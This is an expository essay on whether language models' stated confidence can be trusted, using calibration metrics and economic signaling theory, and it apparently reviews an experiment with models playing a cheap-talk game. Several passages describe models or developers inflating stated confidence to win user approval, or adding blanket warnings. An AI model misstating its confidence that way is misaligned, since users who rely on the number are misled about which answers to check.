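# Can uncertainty statements from language models function as honest signals?

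## Uncertainty statements, and what would make one honest

Large language models are programs that generate text, and many people ask them factual questions through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models sometimes add an uncertainty statement, which expresses how likely their answer is to be right. For example, suppose someone asks which US television station first aired the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, a question that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses to illustrate very obscure facts. The chatbot might name a station and add, "I'm 90% sure."

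The number ought to help the person asking decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up, but they need a reason to believe it. The model could have written "60%" or "99%" just as easily, and only the digits on the screen would differ. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the reader cannot check it on arrival. People make such remarks to each other too, but they usually have something to lose. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychology experiments in which confident speakers persuade at first and then lose credibility once they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged holds up better. It is not obvious that a chatbot loses anything comparable.

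### The forms a statement takes

A model can express uncertainty with a number, which researchers call stated or verbalized confidence. It can also hedge, using a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think", or it can decline to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares all three using short, controlled stories. When a story leaves a yes-or-no question open, suitable replies could include a sentence with "might", "I don't know", or a low score on a certainty scale from 1 to 5.

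Hedges are the hardest of these to interpret. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge out of politeness, particularly towards someone of higher status, so a hedge may have little to do with probability. To score hedges, researchers therefore have to convert them into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual ways to do this: collect human ratings of particular phrases, learn a conversion from a small set of examples, or ask a second model to judge the phrase in context. Numerical statements avoid this step, but they can suggest more precision than the speaker has, since "65%" is often a rounded guess. Refusals are even less precise than hedges, because the reader learns only that the model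 did not answer and has no claim to check.

Chatbots do not always use these forms when they should. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer and colleagues recount that ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

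Research papers also use the word "confidence" for token probability and for agreement across repeated samples, neither of which is a statement by the model. A model produces text in tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every candidate token before it selects the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer. Agreement is measured by asking the model the same question repeatedly, for example twenty times, and counting how often the same answer comes back. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats agreement as a statistic and stated confidence as a self-report. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) makes much the same distinction between implicit and explicit confidence.

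The distinction matters because the reader of a chat window sees only the text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most software acting on a model's output also sees only the text. Good token probabilities are therefore no reason to believe the sentence "I'm 90% sure". Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence unchanged and varying only the preceding text when measuring the answer's token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed whether the token score or the stated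 number was closer to the model's real accuracy.

### Informative, calibrated, discriminating, faithful

Even a plain number can be good in one respect and useless in another. Four properties need separate names.

An uncertainty statement is informative if it gives a reader who knows how the model usually behaves reason to revise their estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It is discriminating if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

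Three hypothetical models answer the same 20 questions and get the same 12 right. Model A writes "60%" every time. Model B writes "90%" on ten answers, of which nine are right, and "30%" on the other ten, of which three are right. Model C writes "99%" where B writes "90%", and "80%" where B writes "30%".

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on all 20 | 90% on ten, 30% on ten | 99% on ten, 80% on ten |
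| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. It sorts answers into groups (bins) with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

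Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Model A has a single group, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its error is zero. B's error is also zero, because 90% of its "90%" answers and 30% of its "30%" answers are right. C's upper group is off by 9 percentage points and its lower group by 50, so its error is about 0.30, the average of the two. With real data, the result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups.

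AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, counting a tie as half a win. With 12 right and 8 wrong answers, there are 96 possible pairs. Every pair from Model A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. For Model B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 63 pairs, the same confidence in 30 and the lower confidence in 3, so its AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96, or about 0.81. Model C ranks the answers in the same order as Model B, so it has the same AUROC, no matter how inflated its numbers are.

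The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Model A scores 0.16 on each of its 12 right answers and 0.36 on each of its 8 wrong ones, for a total of 4.8, or 0.24 per answer. Model B scores a total of 0.9 on its "90%" answers and 2.1 on its "30%" answers, or 0.15 per answer. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the 0.09 difference comes entirely from B's numbers varying with the answers while A's stay the same. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability.

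Only the uncertainty statements from B and C help the reader judge a particular answer. A reader with Model A's 20 answers knows that about 12 are right, which they could have learned from the model's overall accuracy, but not which 12. A reader with B's answers can use the first ten and check the rest. Yona and colleagues make the same point with an example that also uses a constant 60%. To show the effect of weak discrimination, they simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Getting errors down to 5% by withholding the model's less confident answers meant also withholding 52% of its right answers.

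Real models can behave like Model C. Steyvers and Peters present results for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions, where the AUROC was 0.778 but confidence ran above accuracy. A reader who has studied C's record can learn that C is probably wrong when it gives 80% confidence, and can use it nearly as well as B. A newcomer who takes the number at face value will be badly misled. If Model B swapped its two numbers, its AUROC would fall to 0.19, but a reader who knew about the swap could reverse them and still be informed. So informativeness depends on what the reader knows about the model, and calibration lets a reader who doesn't know the model take the number literally.

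Unlike these scores, faithfulness depends on the model's internal confidence. A model that would give the same wrong answer on every run and writes "I'm certain" is faithful but mistaken. Model A is unfaithful if its internal confidence varies from question to question while it keeps writing "60%". The stated number could also be a stylistic habit learned in training, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes as a weakness of stated confidence in general.

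Users can seldom look any of this up for the model they are using. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports covered dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none of them included a calibration result. The review was meant as an illustration and was not a full survey.

### What "honest" means for a signal

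Research on signaling, in economics and biology, studies a sender that has some information and a receiver that has to act without it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) defines a signal as honest if it gives the receiver reliable information about the sender's quality, so that the receiver can act well on it. This definition does not require sincerity. In the paper's example of a male animal whose display reflects his condition, the male need not "know" his own quality as long as the display depends on it. For a language model, the quality that matters to the reader is the chance that the answer is right, and we can apply the definition without settling whether the model has beliefs.

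Reliability on past answers is not quite enough, though. Model B did well on 20 questions, but nothing in that record ensures that the next version will too. Suppose its developer retrains it on the preferences of users who like confident answers. Steyvers and Peters suggest that such training may be one reason models express so little uncertainty. The new version might write "95%" on everything, and readers who had learned to trust the old one would have no warning. An honest signal, in the sense used here, reliably tracks the quality the receiver cares about, and keeps doing so because misusing it does not benefit the sender. Beecher (2021), in *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, regards truthful communication among animals as "hard won" because the interests of sender and receiver conflict.

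Yona and colleagues use "honest signal" more narrowly, to mean a faithful response, one that reflects the model's internal state. A faithful model can still mislead readers if its internal confidence has little relation to whether its answers are true.

### Who is the sender?

The requirement that misuse bring no benefit only makes sense if someone or something can gain or lose. It is clear who that is for a peacock or a job applicant, but for a chatbot there are at least three candidates.

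The most literal one is the model as it writes a single answer. Philosophers have asked whether such a system can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with, and that language models are not. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list three conditions for sanction on this view: other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots may meet the first two. To show why the third is needed, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record, but nothing is at stake for it, and they see little reason to think current chatbots are different. Williams and Bayne instead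 place chatbots at the edge of assertion, as "proto-asserters".

A signaller can become more reliable without having interests. The thermometer has none, yet its readings improve when people press the button. Reliability does need some mechanism that turns errors into corrections, and for a language model that mechanism is mostly training, the second candidate. During reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model to increase a numerical reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same as a mistake. This reward doesn't penalize a false "90%", but one that also scored the stated number would.

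But people choose the reward, and they generally work for a company, which is the third candidate and the only one with money, a reputation and a legal address. Williams and Bayne discuss an account, which they trace to the philosopher Nickel, that likens machine speech to that of a young girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne reject this account of chatbots, partly because in ordinary cases of speaking for someone else, it is obvious who that person is, as it is with the father.

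Courts have treated companies as responsible for what their AI systems say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case about a chatbot that had misinformed an Air Canada passenger about bereavement fares. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for itself, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission", according to CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*. In June 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in its AI-generated search overviews. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court classed the overviews as Google's own content. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way.

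These cases concerned false statements of fact, not stated probabilities, and Google said it would appeal. But the Munich court also found that the overview gave readers no indication that its content might be unreliable, as Richard Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. If such an indication would have helped Google's defense, companies have a reason to attach warnings to everything. A warning on every answer, like Model A's "60%", doesn't help readers tell which answers are unreliable.

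Each candidate suggests a different place for a penalty. Developers can build it into the reward during training. Whoever writes the prompt can state payoffs, for example that a wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses points. Real losses can also fall on the company that deploys the model or on the user who relies on it. A loss to the user alone does not reach the sender unless the user complains, sues or stops using the product.

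## What a costless statement can convey

Nobody is penalized for most of the uncertainty statements that chatbots make, but those statements may still be worth heeding. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that although talk in itself carries no penalty, people act on it, and the speaker may care about what they do. A speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth, even if nobody would punish a lie.

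In their example, a company called Rayco wants to hire Sally for either a demanding job, which suits someone of high ability, or an undemanding one, which suits someone of low ability. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco doesn't. If high ability would leave her bored in the undemanding job, and low ability would leave her stressed in the demanding one, she can tell Rayco which she has and Rayco can believe her. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither could do better by behaving differently, given what the other does.

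A chatbot could be in Sally's position. Suppose its developer earns money only when users end up with correct information. An inflated "90%" would lead some users to rely on answers they should check, and a deflated "40%" would lead others to check answers that were fine. The developer loses either way, so it has no reason to build a model that misstates its chances of being right. When the sender and the reader want the same thing, full revelation is an equilibrium.

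Shared interests make honest talk possible but don't guarantee it. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words have nothing to do with her ability, Rayco is right to ignore them. Economists call this babbling, and it is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game, even when both sides want the truth to be known. The ordinary meanings of words don't rule it out, because in theory Sally could use any code Rayco understood, such as "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low ability.

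Farrell and Rabin consider babbling an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. Listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives a more formal reason to expect informative talk. It studies games in which players must use monotonic strategies, roughly meaning that higher messages go with higher states. Under a standard technical condition, repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse leaves only one equilibrium. Players who keep adjusting to each other's behavior also reach that equilibrium.

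Chatbots may be at greater risk of babbling than people. If users have learned to skip "this may contain mistakes", the developer gains nothing by making the warning depend on the answer, and users are right to skip a warning that appears on every answer.

### A sender that wants a higher number

Most senders share some but not all of the reader's interests. Sobel and Crawford (1982) built the standard model of this case, the Crawford–Sobel model, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected incorrect statements in the proof that its equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

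The simplest version assumes that the sender knows a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, $\theta$ stands for the true chance that a model's answer is right. The sender sends a free message, and the reader, who sees only the message, chooses a number $a$. We can think of $a$ as the probability the reader acts on. At 0.9 they might use the answer without checking, and at 0.3 they would look it up. The payoffs are:

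$$U_{\text{reader}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad U_{\text{sender}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

The reader does best when $a$ equals $\theta$, and the sender does best when $a$ equals $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the preference gap and is known to both. If the gap is 0.12, a sender whose answer has a 60% chance of being right would prefer that the reader treat the chance as 72%. When the sender is a language model, its "preference" means whatever its training or its developer's business rewards.

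The sender can't credibly report exact numbers in this game. If the reader took reports literally, the sender would add $b$ to each one. If the reader subtracted $b$ to compensate, the sender would add $2b$, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain that some communication is still possible because messages can be vague. If the reader recognizes only "probably wrong" and "probably right", the only exaggeration available may be larger than the sender wants.

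To see how vague the messages have to be, suppose they divide the range from 0 to 1 into $N$ intervals, with boundaries $t_0 = 0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N = 1$, and that each message reveals only which interval contains $\theta$. The reader's best response is the middle of that interval. Now take a sender whose $\theta$ falls exactly on the boundary $t_j$. It has to be indifferent between the two neighboring messages. If it preferred the higher one, senders just below the boundary would prefer it too, and they would switch. The sender's ideal response, $t_j + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

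$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives:

$$t_{j+1}-t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length $\ell$, the $N$ lengths add up to $N\ell + 2bN(N-1)$, and this total must be 1. Since $\ell$ has to be positive, the number of messages is limited:

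$$N(N-1) < \frac{1}{2b}$$

With a gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 50. Seven messages fit, because 7 × 6 is 42, but eight don't, because 8 × 7 is 56. With a gap of 0.12, the right-hand side is about 4.2, so only two messages fit, split at 0.26. A sender at 0.26 wants the reader to choose 0.38. The reader chooses 0.13 after the lower message and 0.63 after the higher one. Both are 0.25 away from 0.38, so this sender is indifferent between the two messages. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the right-hand side is 2 or less, so even two messages don't fit and nothing the sender writes is informative.

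| Preference gap $b$ | Most messages possible | Boundaries between them | Reader's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

With no gap, the sender could be arbitrarily precise, but a gap of one percentage point limits it to seven messages. The top message covers everything from 74% to 100%, so the reader can't tell an answer with a 75% chance of being correct from one that is almost certain. Low-confidence messages cover narrower ranges. The sender prefers to be overrated, so the reader has more reason to believe it when it says an answer is probably wrong.

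This vagueness also hurts the sender. Its average loss is the reader's squared error plus $b^2$, or about 0.050 at a gap of 0.12. If it could report $\theta$ exactly and be believed, it would lose only 0.014. A sender that could bind itself in advance to exact reports, which economists call commitment, would therefore do so however large its gap. Training fixes how a model reports confidence before any question arrives, which may look like commitment by the developer, but it only helps if readers can verify what the developer trained the model to do.

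### Which way the gap runs

Ulmer and colleagues note that speakers may overstate or understate their confidence depending on the effect they want, and a chatbot company could have reasons to do either. A company that wants users to approve of its answers and keep using the product benefits from a positive gap, where users treat each answer as somewhat more reliable than it is. A company that mainly wants to avoid blame would like a negative gap, where users treat answers as less reliable than they are, and blanket disclaimers are the natural way to create one. These incentives don't establish how large the gap is or which motive is stronger at a particular company.

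A negative gap reverses the pattern. At −0.12, the split between the two messages moves from 0.26 to 0.74, so statements of high confidence cover only 74% to 100% and warnings cover everything below that. A reader therefore needs to know the direction of the gap as well as its size. "I'm not sure" is the more informative statement when a company mainly wants its product used, and "I'm confident" is more informative when it mainly fears complaints. At −0.25 and beyond, readers learn nothing from a warning, because the company would like to attach it to every answer.

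The direction of the bias could also vary within one product. A company might have its model overstate its confidence about recipes, where mistakes do little harm and a confident tone is pleasant, and understate it about drug doses. A single correction would then be wrong for both subjects.

### A sender that always wants a yes

A sender in the Crawford–Sobel model wants to exaggerate only up to a point, such as having the reader treat a 60% answer as 72%, but not as 100%. Farrell and Rabin also consider a version of Sally's story without this limit. In this version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would claim high ability even if she lacked it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

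A chatbot is in the same position if its developer gains every time a user accepts an answer, right or wrong. If "95%" leads to more acceptances than "60%", the developer would prefer "95%" on every answer. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can't be informative when the sender has such a fixed preference and has information on only one dimension, such as the quality of one product.

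Talk can become credible again when the reader has more options. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) describe a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which is. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither, regardless of which is good. The lawmaker passes a reform only if there is at least a 75% chance that it is the good one, and at exactly 75% is indifferent between passing it and passing neither.

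If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time. But there is an equilibrium in which its advice is partly truthful:

- When reform 2 is good, the think tank always recommends it. When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two-thirds of the time and reform 2 one-third of the time.
- A recommendation of reform 1 is then always correct, and the lawmaker follows it.
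- A recommendation of reform 2 is correct 75% of the time, and the lawmaker follows it half the time.

A 50% chance of a payoff of 2 is worth the same as a certain payoff of 1, so the think tank has no reason to prefer one message over the other. Its expected payoff is 1, compared with 0 if it said nothing. Lipnowski and Ravid conclude more generally that a sender with fixed preferences gains credibility by making its self-serving messages less informative. A shopping assistant that earns a higher commission on one of two products could be credible in the same way if its recommendation of the less profitable product were fully reliable and users followed its recommendation of the more profitable one only some of the time.

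A statement can also be credible if it makes a comparison. In *Comparative cheap talk* by Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), a professor exaggerates so much that employers ignore any praise of a single student. The professor can still credibly rank the students, because moving one up means moving another down. Longer rankings are more informative. If an employer knows roughly how ability varies across students, a student's place in a class of two hundred reveals their ability fairly exactly, whereas coming first in a class of two reveals little.

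"I'm more sure of my first answer than my third" may be easier to believe than "I'm 95% sure of my first answer", because a model that gains from the use of every answer can't rank them all first. A ranking provides discrimination, the property that AUROC measures, but doesn't show how accurate the answers are overall. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that when the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the reader's estimates, the sender can credibly reveal almost everything except that sum. For a batch of equally weighted answers, the missing information would be their average chance of being right, which a reader could get from the model's past results.

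A simple ranking often isn't credible if the sender has much more to gain from one item than from the others, as an assistant would with a sponsored product. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that some comparative statement is still credible, provided the audience knows the sender's bias. In their example, a news network gains four times as much from exaggerating one political scandal as from exaggerating another. Viewers raise their estimate of a scandal's seriousness only slightly when the network plays up the one it gains more from, but a lot when it plays up the other.

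### A sender that may know nothing

All of these models assume that the sender knows the truth and may distort it. A language model might write "90%" without having any information about its own chance of being right.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who know the truth and try to hide it, from bullshitters, who neither know nor care what is true, and he considered bullshit the greater enemy of truth. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) tests this claim in the Crawford–Sobel model. With probability $p$, the sender is informed and has a gap $b$, as before. Otherwise it knows nothing and wants the reader's number to be as high as possible, or in another version as low as possible. The reader can't tell which kind of sender wrote the message. For simplicity, the paper mostly considers two messages, "low" and "high". If every sender is informed, the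 split between the two falls at $0.5 - 2b$.

An uninformed sender that wants a high number always sends "high". The reader discounts "high" to allow for this. The discount makes "high" less of an exaggeration, so informed senders with slightly worse answers start to use it too. The split moves down to:

$$t^* = \frac{3-4bp-\sqrt{16b^2p^2+8(b-1)p+9}}{4p}$$

Both the reader and the informed sender are worse off. For example, if the gap is 0.2 and one sender in ten is uninformed, the split moves from 0.100 to about 0.095, and the reader's average squared error rises from 0.061 to 0.064.

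The result can reverse if the uninformed sender wants a low number and always sends "low". The message then lowers the reader's estimate by less, because it may come from a sender that knows nothing, so informed senders become more willing to use it. With the same gap and one sender in ten again uninformed, the split rises to about 0.23. This divides the range more evenly and reduces the reader's error to 0.054, lower than if every sender were informed. But with a gap of 0.12 and one sender in five uninformed, the reader's error rises from 0.035 to 0.048.

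A chatbot does harm when it writes "90%" but has no idea, because readers can't tell that statement from a well-founded one. A chatbot that falls back on "I'm not sure" does less harm and could even help. But that benefit comes entirely from informed senders changing their behavior in response to readers' reactions, so a chatbot that never adapts to its readers wouldn't provide it.

Uninformed senders also reduce the value of a finer scale. In the standard game, a third message benefits both sides when the gap is small enough to allow one. When some senders are bluffing upward, a three-message equilibrium exists only if the informed share $p$ is at least $16b(1-3b)$, or 68% at a gap of 0.05. Even above that threshold, Srivastava and colleagues found a range in which two messages serve both sides better than three. A percentage scale has about a hundred messages, and this model gives some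 reason to doubt that a sender of uncertain competence should use so many.

### How language models play the game

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game. In each round, a prompt gave the model the state (the number $\theta$, to six decimal places), its preference gap (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. One version of the prompt only stated the payoff rule, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third emphasized honesty. The original plan, set before data collection, covered 12,000 messages from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and some further prompts, for a total of 39,569 messages.

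The reader was a statistical procedure trained on past pairs of states and messages to estimate the state from the message. The researchers measured how much information the messages carried on a scale from 0, for babbling, to 1, for full revelation. At a gap of 0.01, the models scored 0.96, while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.53. At a gap of 0.12, they scored 0.82 and the equilibrium 0.18. The messages therefore carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows for self-interested players. As the theory predicts, they carried less information when the gap was larger.

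The models typically reported the state plus their gap rather than sending vague messages. At a gap of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. This gained them nothing, because the statistical reader learned the constant shift and subtracted it. It made almost no difference whether the instructions emphasized honesty or told the models to maximize their own payoff.

The reasoning models could produce the vague messages when prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the gap. The other four models did so in at most 0.5%. The reasoning models may not have worked out the intervals themselves, since the formula is standard and very likely in their training data. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true intervals with any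 regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited the sender, so it isn't evidence that the models are honest when honesty puts the sender at a disadvantage. The statistical reader inferred each message's meaning from the sender's own past messages, and with such a reader, the sender loses less by revealing the state than by using the equilibrium's vague intervals. When a prompt gave the models the number of equilibrium intervals, their own losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and gap.

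In a separate check of whether the models understood the game, the researchers asked which action would be ideal for each side. The models got both right 76% of the time, short of the 95% target, and Llama did so only 7% of the time. Llama also broke the required message format in 16.4% of its responses, so the researchers left it out of the pooled results. The original analysis software misread messages that named an interval, and reported that GPT-5.5 was using two categories when it had stated all seven intervals almost perfectly. The researchers caught this error by checking the text of the messages.

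The experiment's biggest limitation for uncertainty statements is that the prompt told the models the state. A chatbot answering a factual question has to estimate its own chance of being right, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can. Hasani Balyani and colleagues review earlier laboratory experiments in which people, too, revealed more than the theory predicts. They also cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which reinforcement-learning agents played the game repeatedly and tended to reveal less as the gap grew, so training within the game may bring senders closer to the theory. Repeatedly retraining a model on how users respond resembles that process in some ways.

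### Reading a shifted number

A constant shift, like Model C's inflated numbers, misleads newcomers but does little harm to readers who know about it. If a model adds 12 percentage points to every estimate, an informed reader treats "72%" as 60%. Srivastava and colleagues mention a similar result by Joel Sobel, who found in 2020 that lies don't interfere with the exchange of information if the listener fully anticipates them.

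If the estimates were perfectly calibrated before the shift, expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.12 and the Brier score gets worse by 0.12², or about 0.014, while AUROC stays the same. The shift does destroy some information at the top of the scale, because the percentages can't exceed 100. Every answer with at least an 88% chance of being correct would be reported as "100%", so even a reader who knew the exact shift couldn't tell which of those answers were more likely to be correct.

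Learning the shift is also much easier in the experiment than it is for a chatbot user. The statistical reader had the true state for each past message. A user finds out at most whether an answer was right or wrong, often long afterwards, so they would need many answers to tell a 60% chance from a 72% one. They would also have to relearn the shift whenever the developer released a new version with a different one.

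## How costs keep a signal honest

A source would exaggerate less if it lost something by doing so, which would leave readers less to correct for. Economists and biologists separately developed theories of how such losses make signals reliable, with the economists starting from the case of job applicants.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for telling the truth, so the employer needs other evidence, such as education. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but a level of education $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ in money, time and effort, and costs the more productive workers only $y/2$.

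Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached education level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who reached that level would net $2 - y^*$, which is less than 1 if $y^*$ is above 1. A more productive worker would net $2 - y^*/2$, which is more than 1 if $y^*$ is below 2. With any requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education. After hiring, the employer sees that workers' performance confirms the rule and keeps using it.

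The example works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone $y$, both groups would find the same levels worth reaching. Spence shows that everyone might then get the education anyway, because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive. The requirement could persist indefinitely without helping employers tell the groups apart. Similarly, if a chatbot ran for an extra minute before every "I'm sure", the delay wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because the minute would cost the same in both cases.

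### A price for being wrong

Now suppose that saying "I'm sure" earns a source trust worth 1, and that the source pays a penalty $c$ only if its answer turns out to be wrong. If it stays silent about its confidence, it gains and loses nothing. A source whose chance of being right is $q$ can expect to gain:

$$1 - (1-q)\,c$$

A source that is right 90% of the time incurs the penalty on one claim in ten, so it gains on average if $c$ is below 10. A source that is right 50% of the time incurs it on half its claims, so it loses on average if $c$ is above 2. With any penalty between 2 and 10, only the more accurate source says "I'm sure".

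| Penalty for a wrong "I'm sure" | Average gain if right 90% of the time | Average gain if right 50% of the time | Who says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Both |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | Only the 90% source |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Only the 90% source |
| 9 | 0.1 | −3.5 | Only the 90% source |
| 12 | −0.2 | −5.0 | Neither |

A flat fee for saying "I'm sure" can't separate the two sources, because both would pay any fee below 1 and neither would pay a fee above 1.

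The size of the penalty also determines what "I'm sure" means. The claim is worth making only when $q$ is above $1 - 1/c$, so it means "at least 80% likely" when the penalty is 5 and "at least 90% likely" when it is 10. But the penalty has to grow with the value of being believed. If being believed is worth 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the user is about to buy something expensive, the penalty has to be between 20 and 100, and a penalty of 5 would deter nobody.

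Raising the penalty within the range doesn't improve the sorting, but the better source loses more, from about 0.2 per claim when the penalty is just above 2 to almost 1 when it is just below 10. Spence found the same waste in education. A requirement of 1.9 identifies the productive workers no better than one of 1.1, and they pay more to meet it. If the two groups are equally large, everyone would be better off without the signal. An employer who couldn't tell workers apart would pay them all 1.5. With the signal, the less productive get 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

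The two sources could be the same chatbot answering two kinds of question, provided that it can word its answers differently for each kind. Suppose instead that it can't tell the two kinds apart, and that half its questions are of each kind. It is then right 70% of the time, so saying "I'm sure" is worthwhile for every answer if the penalty is below about 3.3 and for none if the penalty is higher. Changing the penalty therefore can't make its wording show which kind of question it is answering.

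### Peacocks and handicaps

Biologists faced a similar puzzle with peacocks, because peahens prefer males with long tails even though these tails make the males easier for predators to see and probably slow their escape. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) proposed that the tail attracts females because it endangers the male. He called it a handicap and compared it to a test, since a male that has survived despite a large tail must be in good condition. A female would do better with an equally strong male without the handicap, but she can't easily identify one. Zahavi thought a handicap ruled out bluffing because low-quality males couldn't copy it as they could a harmless marker.

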